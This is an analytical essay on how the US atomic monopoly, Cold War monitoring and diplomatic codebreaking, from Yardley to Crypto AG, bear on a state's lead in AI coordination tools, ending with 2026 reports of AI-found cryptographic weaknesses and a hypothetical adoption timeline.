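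Few American leaders knew how few bombs the country had. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a January 1946 war plan that assumed 196 available bombs when there were about seven. President Truman learned the true number only in 1947, and a witness recalled that he "looked grim and gray", according to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002). Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

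Secrecy was still as tight in 1949. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the atomic energy law, asked in a speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said only the atomic energy commissioners, senior military men and a few others knew, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

### The bomb in Byrnes's pocket

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, was the first to try using the bomb as a bargaining tool. In September 1945 he went to London to discuss the peace settlement with the other foreign ministers. According to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*, he thought the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Byrnes wanted to have "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket".

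The Soviets refused to be intimidated. At one tense moment their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference ended with little progress.

The threat wasn't very credible. The ministers were arguing about matters such as peace treaties with Romania and Bulgaria, and nobody expected the United States to start an atomic war over those. Stalin also had a reason to be more stubborn than usual, because he wanted to deny the United States any political gains from its monopoly, the historian David Holloway writes, drawing on Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. If Molotov had given way in London, Byrnes would have concluded that the bomb worked as a threat and used it at every later conference.

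Stimson recommended the opposite approach, which was to offer Moscow a direct deal. Both countries would stop work on atomic weapons and exchange information on peaceful uses, and the United States would lock away the bombs it had. He warned Truman that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip".

The cabinet discussed his idea on 21 September, his last day in office, but spent most of the meeting debating whether to share information about the bomb. In polls that month, about 70% of the public and more than 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries.

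Byrnes came home disillusioned and at first wanted to put off talks on controlling the bomb. By December he had accepted a cooperative plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he changed his mind because he realised the bomb wasn't helping him with the Soviets.

### Who disarms first?

The plan came from Vannevar Bush, who had run American scientific research during the war. All countries would first open their laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical information and admit inspectors, and finally agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime, and every later American proposal faced the same question.

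In January 1946 Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a detailed policy. Acheson's committee turned to a panel under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main expert. They produced what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The Department of State published it as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which presented the plan as "a place to begin".

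The panel didn't believe inspection alone could work. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. The panel therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant itself. No government would then have an innocent reason to operate such a plant, so seizing one or secretly building one would be a warning to the rest of the world.

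The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If the arrangement collapsed, each side would have some on its own territory, so neither had to fear that the other would immediately be far ahead. This was a clever idea, but the scheme also relied on treating nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily make bombs from it, which turned out not to work. The report didn't specify when the United States would stop making bombs, and it didn't discuss punishment, to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

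Truman then asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress liked, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch kept much of the report but made the terms stricter. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The process would start with a survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's, and the United States would give up its bombs at the end.

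Baruch announced his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a proposal that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | A survey of uranium and other resources, then inspection and control | A ban on atomic weapons, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months |
| What comes last | The United States gives up its bombs | Measures to check that countries obey the ban |
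| Who punishes violators | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country under its own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

Each government proposed an order of steps that would protect it if the other side cheated. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway through, the Americans would still have had their bombs and would also have known where the Soviet Union got its uranium, which would have been useful for planning an attack. If Gromyko's had collapsed at that stage, the Americans would have had no bombs, while the Soviet Union would have kept a secret bomb programme and the strongest army in Europe.

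Some Americans saw this at the time. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, told Truman that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave partway through the process after giving up very little. *Pravda*, in the first detailed Soviet attack on the plan, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the process.

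Baruch put more emphasis on abolishing the Security Council veto, which mattered much less. As Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, a great power that broke the treaty would have wrecked cooperation at the United Nations anyway. The only serious penalty left would have been war, which other countries could wage without the Security Council's permission.

Smaller steps might have helped, such as the United States destroying a few bombs each time the Soviet Union opened another region to inspectors. But the Americans could always build more bombs, while the Soviet Union couldn't make a mine secret again once inspectors had seen it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the two sides would have disagreed about how much each step was worth. They also find it hard to imagine inspections that would have satisfied Washington without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

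Even a fairer sequence would probably have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The following month Molotov suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal because the Americans were criticising its absence, and Stalin agreed. But Holloway doesn't think this shows that either man expected or wanted an agreement. Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

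The Americans weren't negotiating very seriously either. By Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposal at the end of December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, which effectively ended it.

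Baruch's terms were one-sided, but the Soviet Union could refuse them and be no worse off than before. To dictate a settlement, the United States would have had to threaten consequences for refusing.

### Calls for an ultimatum

Some people wanted the United States to threaten or attack the Soviet Union while only America had the bomb. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. James Burnham, a political scientist, wanted to undermine the Soviet state from within and bomb its military targets if that failed. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay also favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

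The most surprising advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist. Russell thought that two nuclear powers would eventually fight a war far worse than either world war, and that the United States could prevent this only while it alone had the bomb. Accounts differ on how far he went. One listener remembered him calling for a nuclear attack, while Zaidi and Dafoe also cite research that describes him as wanting to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. A threat that worked would have killed nobody, but if the Soviet Union had refused, the United States would have had to back down or start the war.

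The United States never sent the Soviet Union an ultimatum. The American public had just been through a world war and wanted its soldiers home, and some officials considered an unprovoked attack contrary to American principles. A limited strike would probably have led to a general war in which the Soviet Union occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that such a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American soldiers.

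It's also doubtful that a strike would have worked. The Soviet facilities were widely scattered, and American planners had great trouble choosing targets because they didn't know where many of the sites were. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947, too few to use on guesses about where the sites were.

Overconfidence discouraged an attack too. In Powell's model, a country that is ahead has the strongest reason to strike just before it loses its lead, and American officials thought that point was far off. Many were so sure of their lead that they opposed setting up a system to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

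Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike could have become a realistic option if Washington had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known more about its location. An accurate forecasting tool would have increased both the alarm and the knowledge, so in 1948 it might have made war more likely.

### Berlin

The most serious confrontation of the monopoly years began in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States had about 50 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, but this didn't deter the blockade.

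Truman chose to supply Berlin by air with Britain rather than give up the city or try to break through by land. In July, about 60 B-29s flew to British bases. Newspapers described them as atomic bombers, although none could carry an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949 without driving the Western powers out.

The bomb may have been part of why Soviet forces didn't shoot down the transport planes. They might have held back even if the United States had had no atomic weapons, because they didn't want another war. The blockade was also no longer achieving much by spring, because the planes were bringing in enough food and coal to keep the city going.

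### Shutting out Britain

British scientists had helped to build the first bombs, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that the two countries would continue to work together. But the two leaders kept the agreement from most American policymakers, including Truman, who later ignored it. Congress did not know about the agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor. The act made it illegal to share atomic secrets with any other country, including Britain. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no act if senators had seen the agreement.

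Roitto (2015) finds that the Americans were reluctant to continue cooperating with the British and seem to have used "atomic diplomacy" against them to improve their own position after the war. Britain was still useful to the Americans for keeping information secret. In November 1947, American, British and Canadian officials met in Washington to discuss which information to declassify (Federation of American Scientists).

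Two months later Britain gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb and let the United States have more of the uranium they had been sharing, in return for a limited amount of technical information. This looks much more like a hegemonic outcome than anything the United States achieved with Moscow. The McMahon Act had ended Britain's earlier partnership with the United States, so a poor deal was better than none. Britain's need for American economic aid added to the pressure from the monopoly, because senators who had found out about the veto wanted it gone before they voted on the aid.

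The United States built the restraining institutions Ikenberry describes, but it was much less generous with the technology in which it was furthest ahead. Britain built its own atomic bomb, tested it in October 1952, and then built a hydrogen bomb. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had shaken American confidence and Britain had more to offer in exchange.

### How long people thought it would last

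The monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. The forecasts ranged from quite accurate to wildly wrong.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, scientific administrators | September 1944 | The lead would last three or four years at most |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | 1945 | It could last up to 20 years |
| American war plan "Pincher" | 1946 | The monopoly would probably last until 1956 |
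| CIA | July 1948 | A Soviet bomb was most likely in mid-1953, and possible by mid-1950 |

Bush and Conant's forecast appears in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The CIA did badly even though it was predicting over a much shorter period. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, it repeated its estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb.

Groves thought the Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore and would need a revolution in techniques to use it. He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry, writing in 1948 that it used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils. A joke in Washington at the time was that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. But Stalin was prepared to spend whatever it took, and Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the Soviet programme cost more than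 the American one.

Many scientists understood that there was no single secret to protect. Other countries' physicists already knew the basic science, and Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb was possible. Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project. Groves supported publication, partly to justify the project's cost. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. They also learned of a problem with the reactors by comparing the first two editions, because Groves had cut a reference to it from the second.

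Espionage helped the Soviet Union more. Klaus Fuchs, who had come to the American project with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their scientists copied the design for their first test. Holloway estimates that they could have built a bomb without spying by 1951 or 1952, in which case the monopoly would have lasted six or seven years, still far less than Groves expected.

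### Why was there so little coercion?

The shortage of bombs helps to explain why the United States didn't attack in 1947 or 1948. But it can't explain Truman's restraint in the first year and a half of the monopoly, because neither he nor the planners who thought they had 196 bombs knew about it.

The strength of the Soviet army probably did more to make American pressure ineffective. After demobilising, the Soviet Union still had 175 divisions, while the Western countries had about 775,000 soldiers in mainland Western Europe, Germany and Austria. American bombs could make a war terrible for the Soviet Union, but the Soviet army could still overrun America's allies. In the basic bargaining model, the bomb made war more harmful for the follower, but war would still have badly harmed the leader, so the threat of war wasn't credible in most disputes.

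Moral restraint is harder to judge. Truman had ordered the destruction of two cities, and in 1948 he approved a policy that left him free to use atomic weapons again in a war. But he kept the bombs under civilian control when the military asked for them, and he showed no interest in starting a war. His scruples seem to have been strongest about attacking first.

Domestic politics kept Truman from going far toward either coercing the Soviet Union or cooperating with it. Voters wanted the army home and taxes down. *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) reports that the planned military budget for 1946 fell from $70 billion to $49 billion, with only $15 billion planned for the year after. The same voters didn't want to share the bomb with anyone, which made it harder for Truman to offer the Soviet Union a deal it might have trusted.

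These pressures all operated at once, so this case can't show how much each mattered. A leader with a stronger army, better intelligence and a public that wanted confrontation might have behaved very differently.

### Do nuclear threats usually work?

Two 2013 studies looked for a pattern across many disputes and reached different conclusions. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats made from 1918 to 2001 to change another state's behaviour. Threats by nuclear powers succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for other states. After adjusting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons helped.

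They argue that a threat works best if the state making it could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because they can't occupy a province, and a state that used one to win a minor dispute would horrify its own allies.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* covers crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The side with more warheads achieved its main goals a little over half the time, and the side with fewer did so about one time in six. Kroenig argues that this is because the stronger side has less to lose from a nuclear war and can therefore take more risks.

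The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only explicit demands for change, while a state in Kroenig's study could also win by defending what it already had. Kroenig's 52 observations also come from only about 20 crises. A crisis with several participants counts more than once, so the observations provide less independent evidence than 52 separate crises would.

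Neither study settles how useful a nuclear monopoly is. Kroenig's excludes 1945 to 1949 because the Soviet Union didn't yet have the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann's is more relevant because it covers disputes in which only one side had nuclear weapons, but it would miss a country that quietly gave way before anyone threatened it. It would also miss Byrnes's silent attempt to use the bomb as leverage in London, though that attempt failed. On balance, the evidence suggests that nuclear weapons are much better for keeping something than for taking something new.

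### From bombs to AI tools

Nuclear threats fail mainly because a government can't drop an atomic bomb to get a slightly better trade agreement. That limit doesn't apply to AI coordination tools. A government can use a better forecaster or negotiator in every negotiation, without provoking outrage and often without the other side noticing. These tools can't destroy a city, so they give the leading country less power in a war than nuclear weapons do. In ordinary diplomacy, though, the country that is behind would no longer be protected by the leading country's reluctance to use its advantage.

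Ignorance also restrained the United States, and better tools would remove some of that ignorance. A leading country with good forecasting tools might have a much clearer idea of when its lead would end and what it could do before then.

The dispute over who discloses first applies to AI too, because a leader that asks a follower to open its records to an AI auditor, and promises to share the auditor later, is making much the same offer as Baruch. It would be even harder to check that the leader had kept its promise, because it could hand over a copy of its AI system and secretly keep a better one. A leader could also hide a bomb, but bombs require uranium and large plants, which inspectors can look for.

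Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, and that AI is already valuable throughout the economy. A worldwide authority that owned all the dangerous AI facilities would therefore have to take over a large commercial industry. They add that AI has caused nothing like the destruction of Hiroshima, which was a large part of why governments took such radical proposals seriously.

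Signore Galilei's essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies this history to superintelligent AI and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. That is roughly what happened with nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted, but governments were willing to join it.

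The end of an AI lead may also be harder to recognise. A country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from having more of them, so a follower can get most of the protection it needs without matching the leader's arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would similarly stop being useful. A follower could match the tools the leader started with and still be behind.

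## What happened when one side could secretly read or watch the other?

A government that reads its rival's telegrams has something more like an AI forecaster than an atomic bomb.

### The telegram from Tokyo

In November 1921, the main naval powers met in Washington to limit their fleets. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, wanted the United States, Britain and Japan to keep battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan wanted 5:5:3.5. American and Japanese naval officers thought the difference might decide a war between their countries.

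Herbert Yardley ran an American office in New York that could read Japan's diplomatic code. According to an NSA history, *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Tokyo told its delegation on 28 November to avoid a clash with the United States and to accept a 5:5:3 ratio if pressed. Yardley's staff of 14 had decoded the telegram by 2 December. He compared the advantage to seeing another player's hidden card in poker. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later.

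The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of battleships, so Japan's concession amounted to 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size permitted. Hughes might have won it without Yardley. Ferris (2016), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, points out that Britain also demanded 5:5:3, that both countries had strong bargaining positions, and that the *New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would go. But if Hughes had relied on a guess, he would have risked a Japanese walkout. The telegram's main value may have been in removing that risk, since he learned from it that he only had to wait.

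Japan did fairly well out of the treaty. The United States could afford to build far more ships, so a continued arms race would have left Japan with much less than 60% of the American fleet. Japan also scrapped fewer ships than the United States or Britain, and won a freeze on their new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. It had to give up some of its position on the Asian mainland. Still, compared with the arms race, the naval deal was probably a cooperative outcome.

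The American advantage lasted only one conference. At the next one, in Geneva in 1927, Yardley's office couldn't intercept much and gave the negotiators nothing. Britain's codebreakers were better than Yardley's and could read both American and Japanese codes, but in 1921 they had no access to the cables between Tokyo and Washington. In 1927 they had plenty of access, but the talks collapsed anyway because Britain and the United States wanted incompatible things.

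### Using secrets to find a compromise

Britain hosted the next conference, in London in 1930, and read the messages of the American, Japanese, French and Italian delegations. The civilians and naval officers in the Japanese delegation were hiding messages from each other. For several weeks, Ferris writes, Britain understood the two factions' strategies better than either faction did.

Britain's chief negotiator, Robert Craigie, used this knowledge to look for a deal. Japan wanted 70% of American strength in cruisers and other smaller warships, and the United States wanted to hold it to 60%. Craigie secretly suggested to the Japanese that the United States have the right to 18 heavy cruisers but not start building the last three until the treaty was about to expire. Japan would get almost 70% in practice, the Americans would keep their larger number on paper, and Britain would face fewer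 new cruisers from either country. Ferris thinks Craigie might have managed this without the intercepts, but with much more difficulty. Craigie did what Forethought's proposed AI mediator would do, but he worked for one of the parties, and the others hadn't agreed to share their information with him.

The intercepts also gave British ministers more confidence in a treaty with the United States and Japan by confirming that American and Japanese diplomats were mostly telling the truth. A secret source can therefore reassure the side that has it, but this one couldn't reassure the Japanese about Britain, because they didn't know Britain had it.

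Other uses of the intelligence went badly. When Britain learned that the Japanese navy was trying to block the treaty, it joined the Americans in pressing the Japanese government to accept. The head of the Japanese delegation complained that this would "savour of coercion", and Ferris judges that it only annoyed the Japanese who already favoured the treaty.

The codebreakers also failed to discover that Japan's modern heavy cruisers were about a third heavier than its navy admitted. Either the navy was cheating or its designers were inexperienced. Even the Japanese civilians who negotiated the treaty didn't know the ships' true weight. An AI system that read every message a delegation sent would miss such a discrepancy too, because the delegates can't reveal what their navy hasn't told them.

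### When the Japanese public found out

The United States closed Yardley's office in 1929. Yardley, unemployed and bitter, published *The American Black Chamber* in June 1931, describing how his office had read Japan's instructions ten years earlier. The Japanese translation sold thousands of copies, and one newspaper headline read "Treachery at the Washington Conference". The foreign minister, Kijuro Shidehara, had been ambassador to Washington in 1921. His opponents blamed him for not changing the code and used the scandal to attack the whole cabinet.

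Ferris argues that this publicity, together with news of the pressure on Tokyo in 1930, discredited the naval treaties and the Japanese liberals who had made them. He sees this as an early step toward the Pacific War. He may give the book too much weight, since the depression and the army's ambitions in Manchuria were also turning Japan against the West. But the treaties were still in force when the secret came out, so Japanese nationalists could point to a limit on their navy and say that the Americans had cheated to get it. A leader that used AI to discover a follower's negotiating limits would run the same risk for as long as the agreement lasted.

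Japan also changed its codes. In October 1931 the US Navy reported that it had lost its usual information and that solving the new codes would take its entire staff at least two years. Yardley's biographer David Kahn thinks Japan would have changed its codes anyway, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambler, thief and rotter, but no traitor*. A declassified memorandum prepared for the CIA's deputy director in 1967, quoted in an article republished by Bunk, alleges that Yardley sold his secrets to Japan for $7,000 before the book came out.

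### The host and the supplier

The United States was the host again in 1945, when 50 countries met in San Francisco to write the United Nations Charter. Wartime censorship rules required telegraph companies to hand over delegations' coded messages, and Army codebreakers worked on them around the clock. American negotiators could therefore learn which governments objected to the great powers' veto and how firmly. The companies kept supplying telegrams after the war, in a secret programme that ended in 1975.

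The historian Stephen Schlesinger, who wrote about the intercepts after the government declassified them in the 1990s, argues that they helped the Americans steer the debate and get a charter close to their own draft. Little other scholarship exists to test this claim against. Gowan, in *New Left Review*, calls Schlesinger's book the first "reasonably scholarly account" of the conference.

The Americans would probably have got most of what they wanted without the intercepts. The great powers had agreed on the veto at Yalta in February and told the smaller countries there would be no United Nations without it. The most dangerous dispute was over a Soviet demand that the veto cover even the discussion of a problem. American codebreakers couldn't yet read Soviet diplomatic messages, and President Truman settled the dispute by sending an envoy, Harry Hopkins, to ask Stalin to give way.

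The United States had an even better source from 1970, when the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries over the years. They rigged many of the machines so that American and German codebreakers could easily read the messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The *Washington Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters revealed the details in 2020, using the two agencies' internal histories.

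According to the *Post*, the NSA listened to President Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo in 1978, while he was at Camp David negotiating peace with Israel. President Jimmy Carter was the mediator, so a supposedly neutral party was secretly monitoring one side's messages. This may not have helped much, because Sadat had privately given Carter a list of possible concessions at the start of the talks. The agencies' histories also credit the machines with successes during the Iran hostage crisis and the Falklands War. But the agencies were describing their own work, and few outsiders have been able to check whether any negotiation would have ended differently without the interception.

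The advantage lasted for decades even though customers had reason to be suspicious. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described intercepted Libyan messages in enough detail to suggest that Libya's codes weren't safe. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, but kept buying its machines afterward. The Soviet Union and China never trusted the company or became customers, so its machines gave no access to the messages of the two rivals that mattered most.

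Crypto AG is a warning to anyone offered an AI auditor by a stronger rival or by a company in a neutral country. Its customers chose it partly because Switzerland was neutral, and most of them couldn't find the flaws in its machines themselves. Taking a few machines apart would have helped only customers whose engineers could recognise a weak design.

### Watching that both sides know about

A secret way of catching cheats does little to deter them. Suppose two countries agree to limit their missiles. Either country gains 10 if it breaks the limit unnoticed and loses 30 if it is caught, so it will cheat if it thinks its chance of getting caught is below 25%.

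Now suppose one country has a secret satellite that would catch the other cheating 90% of the time, but the other country thinks the chance is only 10%. The other country expects to gain 6 by cheating, so it cheats. The satellite's owner must then choose between keeping quiet and revealing the satellite by complaining. If the other country had known about the satellite, it would have expected to lose 26 by cheating and would have kept the agreement.

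At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union watch each other openly. They would exchange plans of their military bases and let each other photograph them from the air. That same day, Nikita Khrushchev rejected the proposal, later called Open Skies, as a way to spy on his country.

Open Skies offered both sides the same terms, but the Soviet Union had more to lose. Anyone could already learn a lot about American forces from newspapers and Congress, while Soviet secrecy hid weakness. That same month, Soviet commanders had flown a few new bombers past foreign observers more than once to make the force look bigger. Open Skies would have exposed the trick, much as Baruch's survey of uranium would have exposed Soviet mines.

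The United States spied on the Soviet Union anyway. It flew U-2 planes over the country from 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, and an American satellite returned its first photographs that August. Many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by September 1961 the CIA and other agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The photographs reassured Washington, as the intercepts had reassured London in 1930. But disclosing an advantage can frighten a rival that has no way to match it. In October 1961 an American official embarrassed Khrushchev by announcing that the United States was far ahead, and some historians think this helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba.

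The Soviet Union had its own spy satellites from 1962, and the following year it stopped campaigning at the United Nations to ban them. In the arms agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The two governments could now photograph each other's territory from above, as Eisenhower had proposed, without letting foreign aircraft into their airspace. Both still kept a good deal secret at home, and no American president publicly confirmed that the United States had spy satellites until 1978.

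Satellites were good at spotting things that were large and hard to move. In 1983 the United States found a big radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence didn't allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years but admitted it in 1989. Satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile, though, and they had trouble with small mobile missiles. The 1987 treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles therefore gave each side the right to send inspectors.

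Historians have better evidence that satellites mattered to the 1972 arms treaties than for most of the secret cases, because the treaties explicitly relied on them. Neither side would allow inspectors on its territory, so an agreement without satellites would have required trust that neither had. But satellites didn't create the wish for an agreement. The superpowers had been photographing each other for a decade before they signed one, and they signed only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles.

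### A monitor between two armies

In Sinai, the monitoring equipment belonged to a third country, the United States. Israel had captured the peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and the two fought over it again in 1973. Under an agreement of September 1975, Israel withdrew from two strategic mountain passes, and the United States agreed to warn both sides of any military movement through them. From early 1976, up to 200 American civilians ran watch stations and fields of sensors that could detect people and vehicles. They reported what they found to Egypt, Israel and the United Nations.

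The arrangement let Israel give up the passes without losing its warning of an attack, and let Egypt regain territory and have American witnesses if Israel broke the agreement. Each side also had its own surveillance station in the area, so neither had to rely entirely on American reports. Most of the violations the Americans reported were minor. The mission ended in 1980, after Egypt and Israel had made peace.

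The sensors' effect is hard to isolate, because Israel and Egypt also received large amounts of American aid and both governments wanted to avoid another war. The American presence might have mattered more than the equipment, because an army advancing through the passes would have had to go past American civilians. Still, Israel had refused to leave the passes without some replacement for its early warning, so the monitoring probably helped make the 1975 agreement possible.

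While the United States was sharing sensor reports with Egypt, the NSA was reading Sadat's messages. If Sadat had found out, he might have wondered whether the Americans were also passing information to Israel. A leader that wants followers to trust the tools it shares takes a risk by also using secret tools on them.

### An offer too generous to believe

President Reagan announced in 1983 that the United States would try to build a defence against nuclear missiles, and he later offered to share it with the Soviet Union. A country with both missiles and a working defence could attack without fear of retaliation. If both sides had the defence, neither would have this advantage, and Reagan hoped they could then safely get rid of their missiles.

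At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan that he couldn't take the offer seriously, saying the United States wouldn't even sell the Soviet Union oil equipment or dairy machinery. They nearly agreed to abolish all their ballistic missiles, but the talks broke down because Gorbachev insisted on confining missile-defence work to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

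Reagan seems to have been sincere, but Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the offer. No working system existed yet, so Gorbachev would have had to accept American research now in return for a promise to share technology that might take decades to build. A later president would have had to keep that promise when the shield gave the United States the most reason to break it. Many of Reagan's officials disliked the idea of sharing, partly because anyone who studied the system could learn how to defeat it.

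In 1987 Gorbachev dropped his missile-defence condition for a deal on medium-range missiles, and the two sides signed a treaty that year without any sharing. The shield was proving much harder to build than Reagan had hoped, so Gorbachev had less to fear from it. He could also check American compliance immediately, because the treaty let Soviet inspectors watch American missiles being destroyed.

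### Weak codes in 2026

AI is becoming able to break codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly described two new attacks, one of which seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The two leading American AI companies were more careful with later discoveries. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government and restricted access to the findings, and they weren't publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers.

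VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google had made similar but lesser progress, and that the companies thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power. They had been discussing this privately with the government since the summer. The government reportedly asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, but it is unclear whether all the companies did so.

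The *New York Times* also reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The NSA wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a summary of the report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

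On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, though the government could have tried to keep the discoveries secret and use them to read other countries' messages. Unlike Yardley, who was breaking a code that only Japan used, the NSA also has to protect Americans who rely on the same cryptography as everyone else. If the government had kept quiet, those Americans would have been left exposed to anyone else who found the weaknesses.

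The warning gives other countries a chance to partly protect themselves. They can't tell whether the United States will exploit the weaknesses before they switch to post-quantum encryption, and switching won't protect messages already recorded. After Crypto AG, they may also be wary of the NSA's advice on codes. But the post-quantum standards are public and researchers from many countries have tried to break them, so a foreign government doesn't have to rely on the NSA's assurance that they are safe.

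The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a dangerous discovery. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies, and that people come to trust codes because they have survived attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

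Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which supports her view. This is weaker evidence about China, because both companies are American and have some of the world's most capable models. If Chinese researchers could steal the methods sooner than they could find them, a pause might give some time to replace the vulnerable codes. If they were already close to finding them, a pause would mostly delay the American researchers looking for the next weakness.

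## How long could one actor keep such capabilities to itself?

The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years. Its best AI models are usually less than a year ahead of China's. But a follower that wants AI coordination tools has to wait for three things:

- a model as capable as the leader's
- a negotiator, forecaster or auditor that uses this model
- diplomats and ministers who trust the tool enough to act on its advice

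These three clocks can run at very different speeds, and the leader has to wait for the last two as well. Suppose the leader has a new model today and the follower matches it in seven months. The follower then builds its tool a little faster, because it has seen that such a tool works. With some made-up numbers, the two sides might reach each stage in these months:

| Stage | Leader | Follower with a quick foreign ministry | Follower with a slow one |
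|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Has the tool | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Relies on the tool | 16 | 15 | 45 |

Both followers are seven months behind the leader in models. The quick one still starts using its tool a month before the leader does, while the slow one starts so late that the leader has the advantage to itself for 29 months.

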